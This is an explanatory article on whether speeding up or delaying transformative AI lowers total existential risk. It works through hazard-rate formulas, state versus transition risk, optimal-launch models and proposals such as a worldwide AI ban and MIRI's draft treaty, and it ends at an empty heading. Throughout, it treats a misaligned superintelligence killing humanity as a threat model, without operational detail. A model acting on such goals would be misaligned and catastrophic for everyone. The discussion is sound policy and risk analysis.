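# Whether speeding up or slowing down transformative AI reduces total risk, and how responses to progress change the answer

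## What speeding up or slowing down changes

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its arrival could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. It could also end other dangers by giving people the means to cure new diseases, avoid wars and defend themselves against weapons that nobody has built yet. Governments and firms can influence when it arrives by investing heavily in it, restricting the computer chips it depends on, or banning it. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have written most of the small literature on whether an earlier or later arrival would leave humanity safer.

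Delaying transformative AI would give the people trying to make it safe more time, but it would also prolong exposure to other dangers. Several countries keep nuclear arsenals, and advances in biology may put engineered pathogens within reach of more people. A twenty-year delay would mean twenty more years of these risks without whatever help a well-behaved AI could have given. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, observed that researchers had put much effort into predicting when advanced AI would come and much less into asking which date would be best.

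Some writers on the timing of transformative AI discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of tasks. Others discuss superintelligence, which would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. Either would probably be transformative, and most of the reasoning about timing applies to both.

### Adding up danger over time

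An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow might qualify, but a plague that killed half the world's population would not if the survivors could rebuild. Total risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens, from AI or any other cause.

To get from the danger in a single year to total risk one needs the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write it as δ. The probability S that civilisation survives from now until a date T is then

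S = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt)

The integral is the area under the curve of the hazard rate, or roughly the sum of the yearly hazards. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for 100 years. The area is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. Adding the yearly hazards would give 10%, which is slightly too high because such a catastrophe can happen only once, so the hazard in year 80 matters only if civilisation has lasted until then.

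At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. Any constant hazard, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is above zero only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. If the hazard starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 2% a year, the area over all future time is 0.05 and the total risk is about 5%.

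This year's danger is therefore a poor guide to total risk. A policy may raise the annual risk for a decade and still reduce the total if it brings forward a period of safety. If a policy lowers the risk over the next decade, it may only be postponing it.

### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Transition risk comes from making a change, such as deploying a new technology, no matter how long the world waited first. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) notes that Bostrom called the second kind "step risk" and that Toby Ord preferred "transition risk" in *The Precipice* (2020). The paper weighs the two risks against each other to find the best date to deploy AGI.

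Asteroids are the standard example of state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, if nobody acts to deflect it. The launch of the first superintelligence is the standard example of transition risk. If its builders have failed to give it acceptable goals, the disaster comes during the launch or soon after. Launching in 2060 rather than 2030 makes no difference in itself, though anything the builders learned in between could.

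Natural state risks are small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that puts the natural hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than about 1 in 8,700 a century by the survival formula. The estimate is based on the record of past natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. If these were the only risks, waiting would barely reduce the chance of survival. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk lies in transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. This inference is loose, since nuclear war is man-made but McAleese rightly counts it as a state risk, whose probability accumulates with every year the weapons are ready for use.

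AI itself has features of both kinds of risk. Most timing models assume a single launch that settles the outcome, although in practice companies may release more capable systems in many small steps. A 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones treats AI as something that society runs for a period, with a constant yearly chance of extinction while it runs, which makes AI a state risk. Under Jones's assumption, the total risk grows with the time spent using AI, whereas under the usual one the danger is over once the launch has gone well.

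With a single launch the trade-off is easy to write down. Call the yearly risk from everything else the background hazard, h, and the probability that a launch at date T causes a catastrophe the launch risk, p(T). Assume also, as McAleese does, that a superintelligence with acceptable goals would be able to remove all later dangers. Then

total risk = 1 − exp(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

Delay lowers the first factor, the chance of surviving the wait, but may raise the second, the chance that the launch goes well.

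As an illustration, if the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk is 20% today, an immediate launch carries a total risk of 20%. If the world waits ten years and safety research lowers launch risk to 15%, total risk falls to about 15.8%. If the research lowers launch risk only to 19.5%, total risk rises to about 20.3%. The break-even point is a launch risk of about 19.2%, so in this example a ten-year delay reduces total risk only if launch risk falls by a little more than 0.8 percentage points.

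The answer therefore depends on the rate of safety progress, which is the proportion by which launch risk falls for each year of waiting. This rate is a little under 3% a year in the successful case above and about 0.25% a year in the failed case. Nobody has measured it, and a person's guess about it can determine whether they conclude that speeding up or slowing down reduces total risk.

### What people mean by delay

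The formula uses a single variable, T, for the whole wait, but actual proposals for slowing AI lengthen different parts of it and are not interchangeable.

Progress might be slower throughout, for example because investors put in less money or chips improve more slowly. Both weak and strong systems then arrive later, and people have longer to get used to each stage. Slower chips might also change what kind of AI arrives. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, reports his argument that plentiful hardware lets developers reach machine intelligence by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building, which is probably more dangerous.

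Under a halt at the frontier, developers would keep the systems they have and stop building more capable ones, for a fixed term or indefinitely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban is this broad to prevent an overhang. If chip factories and algorithm research carried on while the building of new systems stopped, unused computing power or algorithmic knowledge would build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. The world would then face a much stronger AI without any experience of the intermediate ones. A halt also does nothing about harm from the AI already in use.

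Finally, a developer that already has a finished system can hold it back before deploying it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, separates this pause from the time it takes to reach AGI in the first place, so that

launch date = time until AGI is available + pause before deployment

If AGI is to launch in ten years, developers could take all ten to build it and release it immediately, or build it in seven and pause for three before release. The pause would let safety researchers run the actual system under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails, and perhaps use it to speed up their own research. Before AGI exists, they have to study its forerunners and guess which findings will carry over.

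The background hazard may also differ between the two periods. Bostrom suggests that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous before anyone deploys AGI itself, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival states. A year of pause late in development could then expose the world to more background hazard than a year of slow progress early on.

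### Faster everywhere, or faster only where it protects

Speeding up is ambiguous in much the same way. A general acceleration makes all technologies arrive sooner, including both new vaccines and new methods of engineering pathogens. One can instead try to change the order in which they arrive, by speeding up vaccine development and slowing pathogen research. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

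Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose own argument is about general acceleration, give a small example of how much the difference can matter. The hazard rate is the product of A, which represents technology that grows more dangerous as it advances, and x, which reflects the protection that policies and tools provide. As protection improves, x shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to A. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power of one half, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is exp(−2), about 14%. If A alone accelerates, so that it grows as (1 + t) to the power of three halves, the area becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero, even though protection improves exactly as fast as before.

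In AI, differential development means speeding up safety progress without changing the launch date, for example by moving researchers from making systems more capable to making them controllable. A person can support this without a firm opinion on whether AI should come sooner or later, and McAleese lists it among the actions that look good under most assumptions.

Carrying it out is harder because technologies do not always stay in their categories. *Superintelligence 27* discusses the book's example of whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular human brain in software. Emulation might be a safer route to machine intelligence than designing AI from scratch, because an emulation could inherit human values. But the research it requires might first produce AI that borrows some of the brain's design without copying anyone's mind, which would probably be worse. Even if emulation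 succeeded, it might only add another transition before the one people feared, the launch of more advanced AI.

### Whose interests count

Two people who agree on all the probabilities above may still disagree about delay because they count different people. On the impersonal view, everyone who might exist later counts as well as those alive now, so extinction is bad above all because it would prevent so many future lives. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, and a death from heart disease is as bad as a death in an AI catastrophe. Suppose that ten years of delay would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million of today's eight billion people in expectation. But on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during those ten years, and advanced medicine might have saved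 some of them if AI had come sooner. On the impersonal view, those deaths must be weighed against a one-percentage-point greater chance of keeping the entire human future, which could contain vastly more people than are alive today.

Bostrom has long recognised that the answer can depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to promote well-being across all generations. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* allowed that the long-term merits of openness might depend on this choice. The person-affecting view does not always favour speed, though. *Superintelligence 27* adds the caveat that once existing people have a reasonable chance of very long lives by some other route, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe and should be warier of trading safety for speed.

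### The positions, and how people respond

The case for delay is that waiting reduces the risk from AI by more than the background risk that accumulates in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour speeding up technology in general, because faster progress shortens the time that civilisation spends in danger. In a 2026 paper that adopts the person-affecting view, Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and then, in many cases, pausing briefly before deployment. Jones and other economists ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth and longer lives.

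Each of these positions assumes something about what everyone else does in the meantime. In a fixed-response model, governments, firms and the public behave the same way whatever the pace of AI, so a year of delay only adds a year of the same safety work and the same dangers. In reality, AI progress may itself bring about a policy response, meaning a change in laws, safety spending or restraint. Rapid progress might frighten a legislature into acting. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early might strike people as pointless and leave them less willing to pause when it would help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model one such response, in which a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. Whether real responses are strong enough to reverse any of the four conclusions depends on how legislators, company boards and rival states behave, which a model of launch dates cannot show.

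## The case for delay: time to make AI safer

Delay postpones whatever good AI would do, so its advocates have to show that the added safety is worth more than the lost time. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that on the impersonal view the lost time is worth almost nothing, although he began with an apparent reason to hurry. Stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars, and supposed that each could sustain 10¹⁰ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. A utilitarian who counts all possible people might conclude that settling it one second sooner does more good than almost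 any charity.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most, whereas extinction would forfeit everything. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the resources remain usable for a billion years and are lost at a steady rate, waiting 10 million years wastes 1% of them, and an extra percentage point of survival is worth at least that much. A delay of a century would waste one part in ten million.

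As Bostrom noted, this holds only on the impersonal view. On that view, the argument implies that the lost time can be disregarded, so the case for delay depends on whether a later launch reduces total risk, which the argument does not establish.

### The best date in a simple model

Binder's model of AGI deployment takes that question as its only one, since its sole aim is to maximise the probability that humanity reaches a good long-term future. It assumes that developers could build a superintelligence at any time. If the system is aligned, meaning that it has goals its builders would accept, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. Let q(t) be the launch risk after a wait of t years, which the earlier formula wrote as p(T), and let the background hazard h be constant. The probability of surviving both the wait and the launch is

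S(t) = exp(−ht) × (1 − q(t))

The extra background hazard from waiting slightly longer matters only in those cases where the launch would have gone well, because in the others humanity was going to die anyway. Differentiating gives

dS/dt = exp(−ht) × [−q′(t) − h(1 − q(t))]

where −q′(t) is the speed at which launch risk is falling. Waiting pays for as long as the bracket is positive. Now suppose that launch risk falls at a continuous rate r, so that q(t) = q₀ exp(−rt), where q₀ is the launch risk today. Its speed of fall is then rq, and the bracket reaches zero when rq = h(1 − q), or

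q = h / (h + r)

Developers should wait until launch risk falls to this threshold, or launch at once if it starts below it. Binder writes the condition in terms of the probability that the system is aligned, 1 − q. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in that probability equals the background extinction rate. In the symbols used here, that is rq/(1 − q) = h, which rearranges to the same threshold.

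Suppose launch risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, so r is about 0.105. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.94%, and launch risk takes about 22 years to fall that far. With a hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is 8.7%, and the best wait is about 1.4 years. The table gives the total risk for several lengths of wait.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Total risk, hazard 0.1% a year | Total risk, hazard 1% a year |
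|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6.4% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 22 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 20.5% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 4.1% | 33.1% |

The answer is so sensitive to the hazard because the hazard sets the launch risk at which to stop waiting. When h is much smaller than r, this threshold is roughly h/r, so a tenfold rise in the hazard makes it about nine times higher. At the higher hazard, a little over a year of research is enough to bring launch risk from 10% down to the threshold of 8.7%. The threshold at the lower hazard is 0.94%, which takes about 22 years to reach if each year of research cuts the remaining risk by 10%. The first year takes a full percentage point off launch risk, but the twenty-second takes off only about a tenth of a point, which is roughly the risk that a year of waiting adds at the lower hazard.

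Missing the best date matters much less than misjudging the hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting ten years gives most of the benefit of waiting 22, and waiting 40 years adds only a percentage point of risk compared with the best date. But if people wait 22 years because they think the hazard is 0.1% when it is really 1%, total risk rises from 10% to 20.5%.

As safety progress gets faster, the best wait before launch first lengthens and then shortens. Suppose the hazard while waiting is 0.1% a year and launch risk starts at 10%. If launch risk falls by less than about 0.9% a year, the best wait is zero, because research removes less risk than waiting adds. The best wait is about ten years if launch risk falls by 1% a year, and more than 35 years if it falls by 2% or 3%. At faster rates the best wait is shorter, because the research finishes sooner.

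The starting level of launch risk affects how long the world takes to reach the threshold, but not the threshold itself. Someone who puts today's launch risk at 90% instead of 10% should wait about 22 years, even when the hazard is 1% a year. People who expect disaster by default can therefore favour long delays while still thinking the world is dangerous without AI.

A government might choose a different launch date from the one that is best for humanity. If it fears losing a nuclear war, the yearly risk to its own survival is higher than the yearly risk of human extinction, so its threshold for acceptable launch risk is higher too. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk, by lowering launch risk enough to tempt such a government but not enough for launching to be best for humanity. This follows only if something else, such as a treaty, would have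 stopped the government in the meantime. Otherwise, a government with a threshold of 8.7% would sooner or later have launched at 8.7% without the technique, and a launch at 5% is safer.

### AI risk against everything else

McAleese put numbers into this kind of comparison, taking most of them from Ord's *The Precipice*. For AI, his own guess was a launch risk of 50% if someone had built a superintelligence in 2022. That is between Ord's 10% for the whole century, which already allows for a serious safety effort, and the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible if nobody had done any safety work. He also guessed that each year of research would reduce launch risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

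State risks are much smaller than that. Ord's estimates for a century are about 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. McAleese's total is about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from safety research. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, the world could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. At his rate, the risk over that period would be about 3%.

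Other new technologies worried him more. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe this century, another 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for the remaining man-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, nearly as much as Ord's figure for AI. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from all of these dangers if it arrived first, but if it arrived last, humanity would have to face them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to increase it if AI risk is relatively low.

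As a rule for choosing a date, this compares the wrong quantities. Binder's condition compares how much launch risk falls in a year of waiting with the danger of that year. Spread evenly over a century, an 8% risk is a little over 0.08% a year. A year's delay then adds less than a tenth of a percentage point of risk and, on McAleese's guess, removes a full percentage point. On his own numbers, the world should wait the full 50 years, and total risk would fall from 50% to about 4%. His worry is stronger if the dangers are spread unevenly. A delay that lasts past the date when small groups can engineer a pandemic might add several percentage points at once.

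McAleese's shakiest assumption is that launch risk falls by one percentage point every year. Researchers usually solve the easier problems first, so going from 2% to 1% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. He expected diminishing returns too, but guessed that more researchers and more relevant work, as the first superintelligence drew near, would offset them. If each year instead removed 2% of the remaining launch risk, which is also one point in the first year, the best wait would be about 125 years, and total risk would still be about 14%. Delay would remain the right choice, but it would reduce total risk by a good deal less.

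A more recent defence of delay requires less progress from safety research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith assumes that civilisation faces a background risk of 0.1% a year and that each person now alive has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year. He calculates that if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

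Carlsmith also criticises allies who sometimes talk as if a pause would be worthwhile even at a launch risk of 1% or less, however slowly safety research was going, or who ask for something close to formal proof of safety before anyone resumes. At a launch risk of 1% and a hazard of 0.1%, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least a tenth of the remaining risk. Past a certain point, holding out for proof makes humanity less safe. Carlsmith would rather have developers stop at each new level of capability until they meet a safety standard for the next, which could be revised as the downsides of waiting change.

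### A worldwide ban, and what the time is for

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt because they believe that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers today grow their systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the output is good, and they understand little of what goes on inside. Researchers in other fields overcome such ignorance by trial and error, but if a superintelligence went wrong even once, nobody would be left to try again. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, they compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not distinguish feeling close to making gold from knowing how to make it. They think the problem can be solved, but that people at the present level of ability are nowhere near solving it and would be poor judges of whether they had.

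Many AI researchers hope that AI itself can work out how to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system clever enough to solve what the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its proposals were safe. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they also reject a joint international laboratory, arguing that a team of alchemists can no more make gold than one alchemist can. They conclude that a ban is needed, and that it must be worldwide because a single superintelligence built anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

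The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them work, drafted such an agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would begin with the United States and China and later include other countries. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to exceed 10²⁵, over ten times the limit. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. If a state persisted in trying to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military strikes against it.

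The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient algorithms and chips, because a limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the halted frontier in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would match it in about four and a half. A real pause would probably slow such progress, since researchers would have less computing power for their experiments. But algorithms are harder for inspectors to find than buildings full of chips, so Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, though he thinks a few years is feasible, possibly somewhat longer.

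*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on the book's website, concedes that a ban would eventually fail because researchers would find more efficient methods or somebody would evade the controls. Yudkowsky and Soares do not want a permanent ban anyway, since they hope that humanity's descendants will settle the stars and become whatever they wish. They would use the time mainly to make people more intelligent through biotechnology. Researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might recognise their own errors before an experiment exposed them, and so have a chance of getting superintelligence right at the first attempt. Even a large number of such researchers would need years or decades, which they would not have during a race. Yudkowsky and Soares say the plan's success is very uncertain, want investment in other approaches as well, and say that people who dislike the plan can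 still support the ban. MIRI lists more conventional uses for the time: stronger international coordination, tougher critical infrastructure and research into safe design.

Binder's model seems to count against their position. If launch risk is 95% and present researchers make no headway, then r is zero, the threshold is 100%, and launching at once is best in the model, because waiting would add the risk of some other catastrophe without improving the 5% chance of surviving launch. Binder noted, however, that the condition only compares launching now with launching slightly later, so it can miss a large improvement further off. Suppose launch risk stays at 95% for 40 years and then drops to 20% because the enhanced researchers succeed. Total risk after the wait is about 23% with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and about 46% with a hazard of 1%. If the plan has only a one-in-four chance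 of working, and launch risk otherwise stays at 95%, total risk at the higher hazard is about 84%, which is very high but still lower than the 95% risk of launching at once.

This conclusion depends mostly on the initial 95% risk. Someone who puts today's launch risk at 10% should refuse the same 40-year wait at a hazard of 1% a year, because the wait alone would carry a risk of 33%. The dispute over a long ban is therefore largely about how dangerous a launch would be today, even though the starting risk drops out of the formula for the threshold.

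Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how to use a pause. He expects it to be short and thinks it should be used mainly for safety research on actual AI systems, with AI doing much of the work. They also disagree about when to pause. Carlsmith wants governments to build the capacity now to halt development if the evidence of danger grows. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the agreement on the book's website, advises against waiting to use that capacity, because its drafters doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

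### What would defeat the case

Waiting a little longer reduces total risk only if rq is greater than h(1 − q), where q is the launch risk, r is the proportional rate at which it falls, and h is the background hazard rate. At a launch risk of 10%, r must be more than nine times h. At 50%, r need only exceed h, and at 90%, it need only exceed one-ninth of h. Estimates of both rates vary widely enough that either could change whether waiting reduces total risk.

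Safety progress might be slow because the work comes too early. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the objections to delay. If research done long before dangerous systems exist is nearly useless, the argument goes, a slowdown today gains little, and developers might do better to get as close to danger as they can and then stop. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows where the danger begins. A ban could also slow safety research by denying researchers the advanced systems they need to study. MIRI's draft allows exceptions, including specialised training runs for safety purposes, but a pause that kept safety researchers idle would clearly do harm and bring no benefit. A pause could also backfire in other ways, such as by building up an overhang.

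A high background hazard would defeat the case for delay even if safety research went well. Only the part of the hazard that a successful launch would remove counts against delay. Carlsmith would not be surprised if the first years after a safe superintelligence were still dangerous, which weakens the case for haste. He is more worried that the hazard will rise during the wait, as existing AI makes biological weapons accessible to more people. In the worked example, an immediate launch carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year. A hazard of about 1.2% a year is then enough to make an immediate launch safer than any delay.

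## The case for acceleration: less time spent in danger

In the models behind the case for delay, each year of waiting carries a fixed background risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this risk depends on the technology the world has. People know how to build nuclear weapons and are learning to engineer pathogens, and better technology might remove the danger. They conclude that faster progress usually lowers total risk, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Their argument is about technology in general, and AI is only one of the dangerous inventions they have in mind. This section starts with their simplest version, which leaves out any policy response. They also have a version in which a richer society gives up more for safety.

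### Counting danger by level instead of by year

Let A be the level of technology, which rises without limit, and suppose the hazard rate δ depends only on A. The hazard rate is always above zero, but it can go up or down as A rises. It might be high at a level where many people can engineer pathogens, and lower once they also have rapid detection and vaccines.

The chance of survival depends on the area under the hazard curve, which is normally a sum over years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the same danger level by level. If technology advances at speed v, a small step dA takes a time of dA/v. The risk from that step is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there, or δ(A) × dA/v. Adding up the steps from today's level A₀ gives

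∫₀^∞ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫_{A₀}^∞ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

Technology passes through every level once, whatever its speed v, and v appears only in the denominator. If v doubles over some range of levels, the world spends half as long at each of them and runs half the risk there, while nothing changes at the other levels. This holds even if the levels ahead are far more dangerous than today's.

Suppose two stages remain before technology becomes safe. The hazard is 0.1% a year in the first and 0.5% a year in the second, and each would normally last 50 years.

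| Path | Years in first stage | Years in second stage | Area | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 50 | 50 | 0.300 | 25.9% |
| Double speed throughout | 25 | 25 | 0.150 | 13.9% |
| Double speed in first stage only | 25 | 50 | 0.275 | 24.0% |
| Double speed in second stage only | 50 | 25 | 0.175 | 16.1% |
| Second stage starts early but ends on the original date | 25 | 75 | 0.400 | 33.0% |

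People living through the double-speed path might well think it a mistake. After 50 years they would have faced a 13.9% risk, compared with 4.9% at normal speed, and the slower path becomes riskier only in year 70. In slides for a 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth".

Most of the gain comes from getting through the more dangerous stage faster. Acceleration reduces risk only if it also brings forward the end of the danger, which is why the last row of the table is an exception to the general rule. In that row, the dangerous technology arrives 25 years early, but later progress slows and the safe period begins no sooner. Total risk rises because 25 dangerous years replace 25 fairly safe ones.

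### If no safe level exists

Suppose the hazard stays at 0.5% a year forever once the second stage begins. The area is then infinite, so catastrophe is certain at any speed. A temporary acceleration removes only a finite part of that area, which doesn't change the outcome. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that acceleration raises the chance of survival if advanced technology eventually becomes safe enough, and cannot make things worse if it never does.

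A permanent acceleration can sometimes make it possible to survive forever. Suppose the hazard is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows as 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If A grows as (1 + t)² instead, the area is 1 and the chance is about 37%.

The claim that acceleration "cannot make things worse" is true only of the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, but the date matters too. A civilisation that stays at a hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that moves to a permanent hazard of 0.5% a year lasts about 200. Someone who doubts that technology will ever become safe therefore has a reason to go slowly, and according to the slides, concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

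At the opposite extreme, if technology stops permanently at any level, the hazard stays constant and above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the past century again, including its nuclear standoffs. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the replays would presumably end in disaster.

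This result counts against stopping all technology forever, which even Yudkowsky and Soares do not want. In the model, halting all progress for ten years at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds about one percentage point of risk, as does a ten-year wait in Binder's model. Here, though, the wait brings no benefit, because safety improves only when technology does. The Progress Forum page *safe stasis fallacy* also describes standing still as dangerous, but it presents the choice as a trade-off between risks, either of which may turn out to be worse.

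### Whether a safe future is coming

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord all held that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The case for acceleration depends on this claim, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad criticizes a different argument, that high existential risk makes reducing it overwhelmingly important. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, without end. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average, and making the present century perfectly safe would raise this only to five. Preventing extinction now has enormous value only if later centuries are much safer, and Thorstad thinks that people have mostly asserted this without giving good reasons.

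Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that their model without policy gives no such reason. They write that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up relies on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They answer in part that this is the only hope available. If the hazard never falls towards zero, humanity has no long future to protect, so a person who cares only about the chance of a long future can ignore that case. This answer doesn't work for someone who also cares about the next few centuries.

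Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect safety. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, which grew into their joint paper, modelled risk as rising and then falling as societies become rich enough to pay for safety. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but objects that it makes consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model escapes this objection, because in it more advanced technology raises the hazard directly and society can still spend enough to bring it down. That reply depends on how society responds, so it doesn't work for the version without policy. In that version, safety has to come from technology itself, for instance from the aligned superintelligence that McAleese expects to remove all later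 dangers.

### When the danger comes from moving

So far the danger has been a state risk. An AI launch is usually a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend the model to cover this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of development as well:

δ = f(A) × v^ζ

The function f(A) allows some discoveries to be more dangerous than others. The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how steeply the yearly hazard rises with speed. Dividing by v, as before, gives the risk from crossing each level:

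f(A) × v^(ζ − 1)

Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level. The risk at each level therefore falls by about 29% if ζ is 0.5, stays the same if ζ is 1, rises by about 41% if ζ is 1.5, and doubles if ζ is 2. Acceleration lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1.

Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model is the case where ζ equals 1. Each new technology carries its own chance of disaster, so developing technologies twice as fast for half as long is equally dangerous. Society can reduce the risk by stopping before the most dangerous discoveries, but not by reaching them more slowly. A ζ below 1 would mean that developing several technologies at once is safer than developing them in turn, perhaps because one monitoring system can cover all of them.

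To judge ζ for AI, one can ask whether taking twice as long over the same advance would make it safer. If it would halve the danger, ζ is 2. There are several reasons to think the value might be high:

- If a new system arrives every month, developers have little time to learn how the last one failed.
- Only so many people can test AI systems well, and a faster pace leaves fewer of them for each system.
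- Outsiders need time to repair software that a new system can break into before a stronger one appears.
- Systems that arrive together may interact in harmful ways that would be easier to notice one at a time.

But ζ would be close to 1 if the danger lay in a flaw that developers would miss no matter how long they looked. Yudkowsky and Soares see today's researchers in roughly this way. Binder and McAleese assume that launch risk falls with every year of preparation, which amounts to a ζ above 1 for the launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ for AI.

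### The speed that minimises risk

In reality both kinds of risk are present, and when ζ is above 1 they pull in opposite directions. Going faster means less time exposed to existing dangers but more danger from each new development. Suppose ζ is 2, and measure speed so that today's is 1. If the state hazard is s a year and the transition hazard is c × v² a year, the risk from crossing a level is

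s/v + c × v

This is lowest at v = √(s/c). If the two hazards are equal today, today's speed is the safest. The safest speed is half of today's if the transition hazard is four times the state hazard, and twice today's if it is a quarter of the state hazard. The safest speed is zero only if s is zero, because with any state hazard, the risk at each level keeps rising as the speed approaches zero.

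The December 2025 version of the paper centres on this trade-off. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, they add, faster growth improves both consumption and safety. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, the safest growth rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it remains positive as long as any state risk exists.

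This claim is weaker than the claim that acceleration is safer. The safest rate of progress may be above zero but below the present rate, in which case slowing down would reduce risk. In the example above, someone who thinks that most of today's danger comes from developing new AI, and that haste makes it much worse, should want progress to continue at a fraction of its current speed.

### Safety that follows the calendar

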